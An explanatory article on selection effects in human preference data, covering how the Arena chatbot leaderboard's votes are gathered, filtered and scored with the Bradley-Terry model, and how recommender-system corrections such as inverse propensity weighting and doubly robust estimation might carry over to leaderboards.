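# Selection effects in human preference data and AI leaderboards

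## How a preference record comes to exist

Human preference data are records of what people liked better, such as star ratings of films, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answer, and votes between two answers to the same question. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train their models on these records and use public leaderboards built from them to judge which model is best. The records are seldom a random sample, because people decide whether to take part, what to ask and whether to give a verdict, and the platform decides what each person compares. When the way records come to exist makes them differ from the population of interest, the difference is called a selection effect.

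The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid service, which sells analyses drawn from the site's users to model developers and other companies, had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue by June 2026. In October the company raised a further 200 million dollars at a valuation of 3.1 billion. The company says it has tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

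### The path of one vote

Arena is free and open to everyone, and its voters come by choice, not by invitation as part of a sample. Most people who want help with a cover letter, for example, will open some other chatbot, so they won't leave a vote on Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' own description of the site, reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, with 77% of conversations in English. Daily votes spiked when the site added new models or updated the leaderboard, which suggests that people who follow AI news were over-represented from early on.

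She also has to be in the right part of the site. A battle is one side-by-side comparison of two models' responses to the same prompt, and Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while both models are anonymous count. If she picks the two models herself, her vote is used for research, not the ranking. If she chats with a single model, there is normally nothing to vote on. But since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of single-model chats into battles, and since 12 May it has counted the resulting votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These battles include earlier conversation and tend to involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding, so adding them changed the mix of prompts that people vote on.

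The user then writes a prompt. The founders deliberately left the text box without a preset question to get variety. Arena's home page now suggests building a landing page, a dashboard, a browser game, code from an uploaded image, a full-stack app or an online shop. None of these is a writing task such as a cover letter. The site also advises users to leave out sensitive information, since it may publish conversations or pass them to model developers with identifying details removed. This advice presumably keeps many contracts, medical questions and personnel files out of the data.

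The site then draws two models and puts one on the left and the other on the right. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes the chance of drawing a public model as typically uniform, with adjustments. The 30 April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave extra sampling of new and leading models as an example of an adjustment. The student doesn't choose the models and can only judge the pair she is shown. This is the easiest kind of selection for an analyst to handle because the platform makes the draw and can record its probability, whereas the probabilities that she came to the site and that she will now vote are unknown.

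She may well not vote. She can choose a winner, declare a tie, mark both answers as bad or keep chatting until one model pulls ahead, but she can also copy the better letter and close the tab. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 3 million votes and "tens of millions" of battle pairings served. If that phrase means at least 20 million, fewer than one pairing in five ended in a vote. This estimate is rough, and the public totals are hard to reconcile. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* claimed 50 million votes in January 2026, while Constantin wrote in June of more than 10 million submitted evaluations. Even so, most battles seem to end without a vote. In the battles that interrupt single-model chats, Arena also drops every case in which the user presses "skip", so the data from those battles don't show how often users were unable to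 decide.

Suppose the student does vote. Her vote still has to survive the filters:

- Arena identifies the most frequent prompts (the top 0.5%) and keeps only a limited number of conversations for each. This removes around 10% of all submitted votes.
- It removes conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, for instance by asking its name. Fewer than 4% of votes fall under this rule.
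- Since September 2025 it has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous.

Each filter has a good reason, but it also changes whose votes and which prompts the score reflects. For example, filtering out conversations in which users ask a chatbot its name excludes something many people do.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the preferences can change which model ranks first on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, because the removed votes were chosen for their influence, and random losses of that size would almost never change the top rank. Still, the leading model's margin can be small enough for a very small selection effect to overturn if it affects the most influential votes.

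Finally, the record may or may not become public. In the January announcement, LMArena said it had openly released 145,000 battles, compared with the 50 million votes, or roughly one in 350. Anyone can run LMArena's published ranking code on those battles. This lets outsiders check the arithmetic, and also the scores if the released battles resemble the rest, but outsiders can't check whether they do. When a developer tests models before release, the results go to the developer privately.

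### From votes to an Arena score

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single score and derives win probabilities from score differences. In the notation of Chiang and colleagues, where ξ is a model's score, the probability that model *m* beats model *m′* is

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

When two models have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of winning. The difference ξₘ − ξₘ′ is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that *m* beats *m′*. Fitting the scores means finding the set that makes the recorded votes most probable, which is an ordinary logistic regression with one coefficient per model.

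Log-odds are hard to read, so the leaderboard converts them to the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of log-odds is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. If model A wins 60 of every 100 battles against model B, the odds are 1.5 to 1, the log-odds are 0.405, and A is rated about 70 points above B. A 10-point lead means that A should win 51.4% of the time.

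A 70-point lead depends on the two models, but also on who is asking, what they ask and which models take part. Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles with model B about code and 40% of those about letters. If half the prompts are about code and the rest about letters, the models tie. If 70% are about code, A wins 54% overall and leads by 28 points; if 30% are, A trails by 28. All three results are correct, and only the mix of prompts differs. The same arithmetic applies to two groups of people instead of two kinds of prompt.

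A model's score can also depend on which opponents it meets. This would not happen if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, but Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that preferences can run in cycles, which no single list of scores can represent. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If every pair is equally common, the three models tie. If the site serves A against B eight times as often as either other pair and fits the raw votes, A scores about 58 points above B, with C halfway between.

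"The better model" means nothing until somebody names a target population, meaning the people, prompts and model pairs that a score should describe. Chiang and colleagues count every model pair equally by default, and Arena weights the battles to match. That is a reasonable convention, though a company choosing between two particular models cares about only one of those pairs. The formal definition of the score uses a distribution over model pairs and votes but has no separate term for who votes or what they ask, so both depend on who happened to use Arena. Strictly, an Arena score describes the preferences of Arena's recorded voters about the prompts they brought. Readers usually want it to describe people beyond those voters, such as chatbot users in general or the staff of their own firm, and selection becomes a problem when they use it that way.

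### Propensity, overlap and missing judgements

The propensity of a judgement is the probability that it enters the record. For the student, it is the product of the chances that she comes to Arena, brings this prompt, is shown this pair, votes, and has her vote pass the filters. If analysts knew every propensity, they could undo the selection by weighting each record by one divided by its propensity, a method called inverse propensity weighting. A recorded judgement that had a one in ten chance of entering the record would count as ten judgements.

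Weighting works only where there is overlap, meaning that every case in the target population has some chance of entering the record. The propensity is zero for a person who will never visit Arena, a prompt that the filters always remove, or a new battle with a model that Arena has retired. Those cases leave no records to weight up. Very low propensities also cause trouble. Suppose lawyers make up 30% of the target population but cast 20 of 10,000 votes. Each of their votes must then count 150 times, so one careless click by one lawyer moves the result as much as 150 average votes.

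Judgements that never reach the record are missing data, which statisticians classify by what the gaps depend on. The harmless kind is data missing completely at random, as when a server fault destroys one vote in fifty, regardless of who cast it or which model won. This makes the scores slightly noisier but does not bias them.

Data are called "missing at random", somewhat misleadingly, when the gaps depend only on features the analyst can observe. For example, programmers might vote after 20% of their battles and letter-writers after 5%, while within each group the chance of voting is the same whichever model they preferred. The raw total then overrepresents programmers, but an analyst who can tell the groups apart can compute a result for each and average them in the right proportions. Arena's rule for frequent prompts creates gaps of this kind if the choice of which conversations to keep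 does not depend on which model won, because the loss then depends on the text of the prompt, which is recorded.

The difficult sort is data missing not at random, where whether a judgement is recorded depends on the judgement itself, even after accounting for the observed features. The student who got a good letter from one model leaves satisfied without voting, but she might have voted if both letters had been poor. The same problem can distort a ranking. Suppose the target population likes two models equally, but people who prefer A's response vote 11% of the time and people who prefer B's vote 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 battles, A gets 55 votes and B gets 50. The one-percentage-point difference in voting rates alone gives A a 17-point lead on the Elo scale.

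It is often unclear whether the recorded features of an example fully explain why votes are missing. Frauen and colleagues give the case of annotators who are less likely to rate especially difficult or long examples. If difficulty and length explain the whole gap, an analyst can adjust for them. But if the people who gave up on a long answer would have judged it more harshly than those who finished it, adjusting for length will not correct the score. An analyst cannot tell from the recorded votes which is true, because the answer depends on votes that nobody cast. Someone would have to collect those votes, for example by paying a random sample of users who did not vote to give a verdict.

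### Why more votes do not remove the error

Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score and a rank spread for each model, which it defines as the range from the best to the worst rank that all the models' intervals allow. Both shrink as votes accumulate. In the earlier example of two equally liked models, after 1,000 votes on that pair, the 95% interval around A's apparent 17-point lead runs from about −5 to 38, which includes the true value, zero. After 100,000 votes, it runs from about 14 to 19. The interval now excludes zero because the extra votes have made the estimate more precise, but it is still an estimate of the wrong quantity.

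A confidence interval measures only how far the score would move if the same process produced another batch of votes. That batch would come from the same visitors with the same clicking habits. Frauen and colleagues note that when automated judges favour long responses, judging more examples "only refines the biased estimate", and the same logic applies to selected votes. Arena's policy states that its scores remain unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. The weighting gives that claim a sound basis for the choice of model pairs, but the claim does not extend to who visits, what they ask or whether they vote.

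### Selection and biased judgement

Selection effects are often confused with bias in voters' judgement. For example, voters may like long, heavily formatted answers more than the content deserves. If every member of the target population voted in every battle, this bias would remain but a selection effect would disappear, so considering that case helps tell the two apart.

The remedies also differ. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced style control, which adds measures of the responses' style to the regression so that the model scores no longer include the part of the vote that style explains. This adjusts the analysis of the votes cast but cannot account for missing votes. Weighting the votes to match a target population, in turn, would not remove a preference for longer responses.

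If people who enjoy long answers are also keener to vote, the record will show a stronger taste for length than the mild one in the wider population. Whether that taste is an error depends on what the score is for. It belongs in a measure of which answers people enjoy, but finding out which answers are correct requires some measurement besides votes.

### From the leaderboard into training

Selected votes also affect the models trained on them. The Bradley-Terry model underlies the two standard methods for training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model, a program that predicts which response people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. With either method, the chatbot learns to satisfy preferences that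 are over-represented in the record.

Arena's data reach developers in several ways. The company shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models. LMArena has also told its users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained" and which ones get released. This is the company's own account of its influence, but developers who pay for its analyses presumably intend to use them.

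Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models using reward models trained on millions of its users' preferences, a feature its *Product Changelog* lists as AutoEvals under 30 July. As Arena describes it, the model under test answers real prompts from the site, the reward model compares its answers with those of other models, and the results replace human votes in the usual ranking calculation. Because a reward model returns a result for every comparison, this avoids the problem of people leaving without voting, but the model was trained on the preferences of those who did vote.

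## Film, music and shopping ratings: where the corrections come from

Developers of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, songs and products, had to deal with selected ratings years before anyone ranked chatbots by votes. A film service tries to predict how much each customer would like each film, but it has ratings only from customers who chose to watch the film and then rated it. People mostly choose films they expect to like, so the average recorded rating is higher than it would be if every customer watched and rated every film. A program trained on these ratings tends to overestimate how much people would like the films they avoided.

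To measure this gap, researchers need two sets of ratings from the same people, one for items they chose and one for items assigned to them at random. Two such datasets, Yahoo! R3 for songs and Coat for coats, have become standard tests.

### Chosen songs and random songs

*Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) uses ratings from LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, where listeners could give the song that was playing one to five stars. The dataset, now known as Yahoo! R3, covers 15,400 listeners and 1,000 songs. Every listener had rated at least 10 of the songs in ordinary use, and 5,400 of them also rated 10 songs that the researchers drew at random. The random songs received far fewer high ratings than the songs rated in ordinary use.

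The random ratings come from a 2006 survey described in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007). Listeners could play a 30-second clip of each song before rating it. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song both in the survey and while listening to the radio, and the two ratings agreed well. The gap therefore comes mainly from which songs people had rated, rather than from people rating more harshly in the survey.

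About 65% of respondents said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Nearly 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs that leave them neutral. Going by these answers, strong feelings in either direction lead to a rating. The records look different. Marlin and colleagues compared the random and ordinary ratings of 400 listeners to estimate the propensity for each number of stars:

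| Rating the listener would give | Chance that it is in the record |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was about 16 times as likely to be recorded as a one-star opinion. This probably differs from the survey answers because LaunchCast let listeners steer their stations towards music they liked, so they seldom heard songs they would hate and had few chances to rate them. The propensity combines the chance of hearing a song with the chance of rating it once heard, and here the platform's selection of which songs to play added to the listener's selection of which to rate.

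Selected ratings also undermine the usual test of a prediction program, which is to hide some of the recorded ratings and see how well the program predicts them. Marlin and Zemel trained several programs on ratings of songs that users had chosen themselves, then tested them on both random and self-chosen songs. The programs that modeled how ratings go missing did best on random songs, but a plain program without such a model predicted ratings of self-chosen songs significantly better. A developer with only self-chosen ratings would have picked the plain program and had no sign that it did worse on random songs.

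### Weighting each rating by its propensity

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought inverse propensity weighting to this problem. The paper compares recommending a film to giving a patient a drug. In both cases, researchers see the outcome only for people who received the treatment, and those people are not a random sample.

Take $U$ users and $I$ items, and let $\delta_{u,i}$ be whatever the analyst wants to average for user $u$ and item $i$. It could be the rating itself or the error in a predicted rating. Let $O_{u,i}$ equal 1 if the rating is in the record and 0 if it is not, and let $P_{u,i}$ be its propensity. The target is the average over all user-item pairs:

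$$R = \frac{1}{U I}\sum_{u,i}\delta_{u,i}$$

The IPW estimate uses only the recorded pairs and divides each value by its propensity:

$$\hat R_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{U I}\sum_{(u,i):\,O_{u,i}=1}\frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

To see why this is unbiased, write the sum over all pairs and multiply each term by $O_{u,i}$, which removes the unrecorded ones. The ratings are fixed and only $O_{u,i}$ is random. It equals 1 with probability $P_{u,i}$ and 0 otherwise, so its average value is $P_{u,i}$, which cancels the propensity in the denominator:

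$$E\big[\hat R_{\text{IPW}}\big] = \frac{1}{U I}\sum_{u,i}\frac{E[O_{u,i}]}{P_{u,i}}\,\delta_{u,i} = \frac{1}{U I}\sum_{u,i}\frac{P_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}\,\delta_{u,i} = R$$

The proof requires correct propensities and overlap, meaning that every propensity must be above zero so that it can cancel. The propensity may depend on the rating itself, so ratings need not be missing at random, but the analyst must know the propensity for each recorded rating.

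Suppose there are 1,000 possible ratings. Half would be five stars and half one star, so the true mean is 3.0. A five-star rating enters the record with probability 0.20 and a one-star rating with probability 0.02, which is close to the LaunchCast figures. On average the record then holds 100 five-star and 10 one-star ratings, and the raw mean is 510 / 110, or 4.64. IPW counts each five-star rating 5 times and each one-star rating 50 times:

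$$\frac{100 \times 5 \times 5 + 10 \times 50 \times 1}{1000} = \frac{2500 + 500}{1000} = 3.0$$

The same skew can make the worse of two systems look better. Schnabel and colleagues showed this with film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation website. They filled in the missing ratings with estimates to get a complete table, then hid 95% of it, keeping high ratings more often than low ones. One set of predictions mistook some one-star films for five-star films. Another made the same number of mistakes, but on four-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Calculated from only the remaining ratings, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, which reversed the order because few one-star films remained. IPW recovered the true errors.

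### Where the propensities come from

In that simulation, the researchers knew every propensity because they had hidden the ratings themselves. Schnabel and colleagues call this the experimental setting, which also includes an advertising system that decides which ad each person sees. In the observational setting, people choose for themselves and the analyst has to estimate the propensities. Arena involves both settings, because it draws the model pairs itself but users decide whether to visit and vote.

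Schnabel and colleagues used two ways of estimating propensities. Naive Bayes assumes that the propensity depends only on the number of stars, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(O=1 \mid Y=r) = \frac{P(Y=r \mid O=1)\;P(O=1)}{P(Y=r)}$$

In the worked example, one-star ratings make up 10 of the 110 records, 11% of all possible ratings are recorded, and half of all possible ratings are one star. The estimated probability that a one-star rating is recorded is 0.0909 × 0.11 / 0.5, or 0.02, which is correct. The ordinary records supply both numbers in the numerator, but the denominator, the share of one-star opinions among all possible ratings, can come only from a random sample.

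The alternative, logistic regression, uses features such as the customer's age or whether the shop promoted the item to predict whether a rating exists. It needs no random sample, but it assumes that once these features are taken into account, the rating itself doesn't affect whether it is recorded.

The researchers used naive Bayes for Yahoo! R3, setting aside 5% of the random ratings (2,700 of 54,000) to estimate the true share of each star value. For logistic regression they created Coat. They asked 290 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks, to browse a simulated shop with 300 coats and find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 that the researchers picked at random. For both datasets, the prediction program was matrix factorisation, a standard method that gives each user and each item a short list of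 numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The table gives the mean squared error on random items:

| Dataset | Without weights | With IPW | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 1.891 | 0.989 | 48% |
| Coat | 1.202 | 1.093 | 9% |

These are real improvements on real ratings, but both datasets randomise only which items people rate. LaunchCast listeners joined the survey by clicking a link, and Mechanical Turk workers pick their own tasks. The tests therefore measure how well a correction deals with people's choice of songs and coats, but not whether it would work for people who never took part.

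### Large weights, clipping and self-normalisation

IPW removes bias but increases variance. In the worked example, the 10 one-star ratings carry as much total weight as the 100 five-star ratings. If there happened to be 7 or 13 one-star ratings instead of 10, the estimate would be 2.85 or 3.15. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here, the 110 ratings are equivalent to about 36 equally weighted ones.

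For this reason, estimated propensities can give a more accurate result than the true ones. If the record happens to contain 13 one-star ratings and the analyst knows that half of all opinions are one star, the naive Bayes estimate of the propensity is 0.026 instead of 0.02. The weights shrink accordingly, and the estimated average returns to 3.0. Schnabel and colleagues saw this effect in their simulations.

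The variance grows quickly as propensities get smaller. Saito (2019), in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback*, estimated each film's propensity from its number of ratings relative to the most-rated film. Expanding the data from films with at least 50 ratings to all films lowered the smallest propensity from 0.0859 to 0.0017. This made the largest weight about 50 times as big, and the weighted program's predictions got worse.

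Clipping limits the damage from very large weights by capping them. Suppose that one-star ratings in the worked example enter the record with a probability of only 0.002. A sample then contains on average one such rating, with a weight of 500, and 37% of samples contain none. Capping the weight at 100 lowers the average estimate from 3.0 to 2.6, but the typical (root mean square) error falls from 0.55 to 0.47 because the estimate varies much less. With the original propensity of 0.02, a cap of 25 would raise the typical error from 0.27 to 0.34. Clipping therefore helps only when the largest weights are extreme. Schnabel and colleagues similarly concluded from their error bound that overestimating small propensities can help if it reduces the variance more than it adds bias.

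Now suppose the analyst simply gets the propensity wrong, and takes 0.04 for the one-star ratings when the truth is 0.02. Each of them counts 25 times instead of 50, and IPW gives 2.75. The weights now add up to only 750, but the formula still divides by 1,000, as if the missing 250 ratings were worth zero stars. Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead:

$$\hat R_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_{(u,i):\,O_{u,i}=1}\delta_{u,i}/P_{u,i}}{\sum_{(u,i):\,O_{u,i}=1}1/P_{u,i}}$$

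This gives 2,750 / 750, or 3.67, which is further from the truth than plain IPW's 2.75. But plain IPW's error is smaller only because of how the ratings are numbered. If the service labelled them −2 to 2 instead of 1 to 5, plain IPW would give the equivalent of 3.5 stars, while the self-normalised estimate would still be 3.67. Self-normalisation also keeps the estimate within the range of the ratings, but it can't correct the wrong propensity, which makes five-star opinions look twice as common as one-star opinions.

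Self-normalisation helps when the total number of records fluctuates. If a busy week brings in 20% more ratings of both kinds, plain IPW rises from 3.0 to 3.6, while the self-normalised estimate stays at 3.0. Self-normalisation often reduces variance but introduces a small bias. In the MovieLens simulation, it reduced variance when the researchers estimated prediction error but not when they estimated ranking quality. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Raja and Vats (2025) found that self-normalisation gave steadier estimates in simulated data. They also added a penalty on extreme weights during training, but both the estimates and the effective sample size still got worse when exposure was extremely uneven.

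### Not seen or not liked

Many services have no star ratings, only clicks, plays and purchases. A listener who has never played a song may have seen it and passed it over, or may not know it exists. Exposure means whether a person was shown, or noticed, an item they could have judged. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) treats exposure as a hidden variable and estimates it together with people's tastes.

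Their model starts with a probability $\mu$ that the user has been exposed to the item. Without exposure there can be no click. With exposure, the chance of a click depends on how well the item suits the user. When there is no click, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the user saw the item anyway. In a simplified version, where $c$ is the chance that she would click if she saw it, this is

$$P(\text{seen} \mid \text{no click}) = \frac{\mu\,(1-c)}{\mu\,(1-c) + (1-\mu)}$$

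Suppose a Radiohead fan had an even chance of coming across any given song. If she hasn't played a Radiohead song that she would play 90% of the time she came across it, the probability that she came across it is 9%. For an unplayed song by a singer she cares little about, which she would play 5% of the time, the probability is 49%. The missing Radiohead play is therefore weak evidence of dislike, while the other is stronger. The algorithm uses its current estimate of her tastes to estimate which songs she came across, updates its estimate of her tastes, and repeats both steps until its predictions stop improving.

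The starting probability can come from an item's popularity or from other information, such as location. A New Yorker who has never visited a restaurant in Las Vegas probably hasn't rejected it, but if the restaurant is in New York, her not visiting is better evidence of her tastes.

Liang and colleagues compared their model with a standard method that gives every missing click the same reduced weight. They used NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right items are nearer the top of the ranking. Their model scored higher than the standard method for songs (0.263 versus 0.255), bookmarked papers (0.159 versus 0.149) and clicks on scientific preprints (0.157 versus 0.154), but lower for visits to venues (0.116 versus 0.118). Using the topics of papers to predict exposure raised the bookmark score further, to 0.165.

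These gains are small, and the test could not show whether the model had identified unseen items correctly. The test used held-out clicks from the same records, so every correct answer was an item that the user had both seen and chosen. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because when a user hasn't clicked an item, the model treats a good predicted match as evidence that the user never saw it. The model therefore can't distinguish a Radiohead fan who heard the band's new song and hated it from one who never heard it.

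More recent work has not removed this problem. In *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that without a log of what appeared on the screen, historical data cannot reliably distinguish items a user wasn't shown from items that didn't interest them. Their method lets exposure change over time, for example when a product is new or heavily promoted, but it relies on assumptions such as that a service shows similar items at the same time. A platform that logs its displays doesn't need this assumption, but it still has to work out what people noticed. Click position models were developed to do this for search results.

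### Combining weights with predictions

Doubly robust estimation combines IPW with a guess for every case, recorded or not. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*, give the formula. Written in the notation used above, with $\hat\delta_{u,i}$ for the guess and $\hat P_{u,i}$ for the estimated propensity, it is

$$\hat R_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{U I}\sum_{u,i}\left[\hat\delta_{u,i} + \frac{O_{u,i}\,(\delta_{u,i}-\hat\delta_{u,i})}{\hat P_{u,i}}\right]$$

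The method averages the guesses, then corrects that average using the errors in the recorded cases, each weighted by the inverse propensity. In the worked example, suppose the 500 five-star opinions are all about rock songs and the 500 one-star opinions are all about jazz. The analyst correctly guesses five stars for rock but guesses two for jazz, so the average guess is 3.5. The 10 recorded jazz ratings are each one star below the guess. With the correct propensity of 0.02, each error counts 50 times, so the correction is −0.5 and the result is 3.0. If the analyst had correctly guessed one star for jazz, there would be no error to correct, and the result would be 3.0 whatever propensity the analyst used.

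The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is unbiased if either the guesses or the propensities are right. If both are wrong, the errors multiply. With a propensity of 0.04, a guess of two stars gives 3.25, and a guess of 1.2 stars gives 3.05. A moderately good guess can therefore make up for much of the error in a poor propensity. *Multiple Robust Learning for Recommendation* (2022) extends the idea to several candidate models of each kind. According to Li and colleagues, the estimate is then unbiased if any one of the models is accurate.

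### When the assumptions fail

Schnabel and colleagues reported that IPW beat unweighted training even with badly estimated propensities. But in the simulation behind this result, the chance of losing a rating depended only on its number of stars, exactly as naive Bayes assumes. The researchers made the estimates worse by shrinking the random sample, so the estimates were noisy but had the right form. Saito tried propensities of different forms on Yahoo! R3, with these mean squared errors on random songs:

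| Basis for the propensities | Error |
|---|---|
| No weighting | 1.907 |
| How many ratings the user gave | 1.712 |
| How many ratings the song received | 1.940 |
| Both counts | 1.979 |
| Number of stars, without random ratings | 1.954 |
| Number of stars, with random ratings | 1.055 |

Three of the four estimates made without random ratings were worse than no correction. On Coat, where the chosen and random ratings differ less, most of the estimates hardly changed the error. Saito also proposed a method whose last step needs no propensities. Two programs predict the missing ratings, and a third learns from the predictions they roughly agree on. Without random ratings, the method brought the error on Yahoo! R3 down to between 1.35 and 1.51, still well above 1.055.

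Estimating propensities from popularity is still common. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that this tends to understate the exposure of rarely chosen items, which people may find through friends or by exploring, so those items get too much weight. The researchers blend each estimate with a second, collection-wide one and phase the weights in gradually during training. Their method beat earlier ones on six datasets. The test sets represent every item equally but still consist of things that people chose, so they test the correction for popularity but not for self-selection.

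A hidden confounder is a cause the analyst cannot observe that affects both what people think and whether they rate. Suppose 1,000 listeners look identical in the data and 20% of them rate a song. Half are in a good mood, would give four stars and rate 30% of the time. The others would give two stars and rate 10% of the time. The true mean is 3.0, but the data contain 150 four-star and 50 two-star ratings, so IPW with the apparently correct propensity of 0.20 gives 3.5. Doubly robust estimation also gives 3.5, even if it starts from the correct average guess of 3.0. Li and colleagues prove that with hidden confounding, both methods stay biased even when the propensities and guesses are exactly right given the observed features.

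Analysts usually cannot use the records to check for hidden confounders. Xiao, Chen and Wang (2023), in *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of customers' finances, which affect what they buy but which most services cannot measure. A service that ignores customers' finances will recommend too many cheap products. Other people's opinions can also be a confounder, since users give different ratings before and after reading them.

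Having no overlap is worse, because even correct propensities don't help. If one-star opinions never entered the record in the worked example, plain IPW would give 2.5 and the self-normalised version 5.0. Doubly robust estimation would fill in the missing half with the analyst's guess. An analyst who knows only that half of the opinions are missing can say that the mean lies between 3.0 and 5.0, but needs a further assumption to be more precise.

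### How far a few random ratings help

The most reliable remedy in these studies is a small random sample. Marlin and colleagues used 4,000 random ratings from 400 listeners to estimate the propensities, then predicted how 5,000 other listeners would rate random songs. The average error fell from 1.21 stars to 0.71. The gain was much smaller when they learned the propensities from the ordinary ratings and used the random-sample estimates only as a starting point, because the fitted model treated almost every missing rating as two stars.

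Li and colleagues gave several methods 2,700 random ratings from Yahoo! R3 and scored how well each one ranked songs, using NDCG for the top five:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ratings only | 0.550 |
| Ordinary and random ratings pooled | 0.554 |
| IPW | 0.549 |
| Doubly robust | 0.550 |
| AutoDebias | 0.645 |
| AutoDebias with balancing | 0.670 |

Training on the random ratings alone gave the worst results, since 2,700 ratings are far too few to learn the tastes of 15,400 people. Adding them to about 312,000 ordinary ratings barely helped because they were so outnumbered. AutoDebias, an earlier method, uses the random ratings to adjust its weights and guesses until a program trained on ordinary ratings predicts the random ones well. Li and colleagues added the balancing step to counter hidden confounders. It reweights the ordinary ratings again so that the average error on them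 matches the average error on the random ratings.

The table also shows that IPW and doubly robust estimation did not improve the ranking. In Saito's results, too, the weighting that cut the squared error from 1.907 to 1.055 left the ranking score for the top three songs unchanged at 0.351. The weights probably lowered most predictions by a similar amount, which brings the predicted ratings closer to the true ones without changing the order of the songs. A correction to a leaderboard may likewise improve the scores without improving the order, which matters at least as much.

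Random ratings are hard to collect because users dislike being served random items. A leaderboard would need fewer of them than a recommender does for the same purpose, because it estimates only one score per model, whereas Yahoo! R3 has 15.4 million possible ratings to predict. Detecting small leads would still take many votes. To tell a true 10-point lead from a tie, Arena would need nearly 5,000 votes on that pair of models from a random sample of the target population.

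### From ratings to votes

IPW carries over most easily to Arena's choice of model pairs and least easily to the user's decision to vote. The table matches the parts of a recommender dataset to those of a chatbot leaderboard.

| Recommender | Leaderboard | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| User | Voter | Yahoo! R3 has about 20 self-chosen ratings per listener. Arena's early data had fewer than three votes per user, too few to estimate one person's voting habits. |
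| Item | Model pair | A song is the same for every listener. A model pair writes new responses to each prompt, so analysts have to group similar prompts before they can estimate propensities. |
| Exposure | Display | Arena chooses the pair and can log it, so analysts don't have to guess what appeared on the screen. The log does not show whether the voter read both responses. |
| Rating | Vote | A rating judges one item, while a vote compares two responses. A missing vote may mean that both were good, that both were bad or that the user saw no difference. |

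## Which models Arena puts against each other

Arena draws the two models in each battle and can log the probability of every draw. It can therefore correct a selection effect caused by the draw, at least for models it still serves.

Arena has drawn some pairs of models far more often than others. In the early data that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4 Turbo met Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles, while Gemini Pro met Llama 2 7B in only 30. The founders made the draw uneven on purpose, because it takes more votes to establish a winner when two models are close in strength. Arena also changes the draw as models are added and removed (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

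Showing some pairs more often than others hardly affects the win rate within a single pair. If voters prefer A to C 80% of the time, the recorded share will be close to 80% whether the site serves that pair 1,000 or 10,000 times. The uneven sampling causes problems when the Bradley-Terry model combines all the pairs into one score per AI model.

### Three models and two different leaders

Suppose voters prefer A to B in 45% of battles, B to C in 60% and A to C in 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two figures imply that A beats C only 55% of the time, so no set of scores can reproduce all three. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise, and pairs with more battles influence it more.

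| How the site serves and weights the pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | A leads B by about 24 points |
| A against B ten times as often as the other pairs, no weighting | B leads A by about 27 points |
| A against B ten times as often, with IPW | A leads B by about 24 points |

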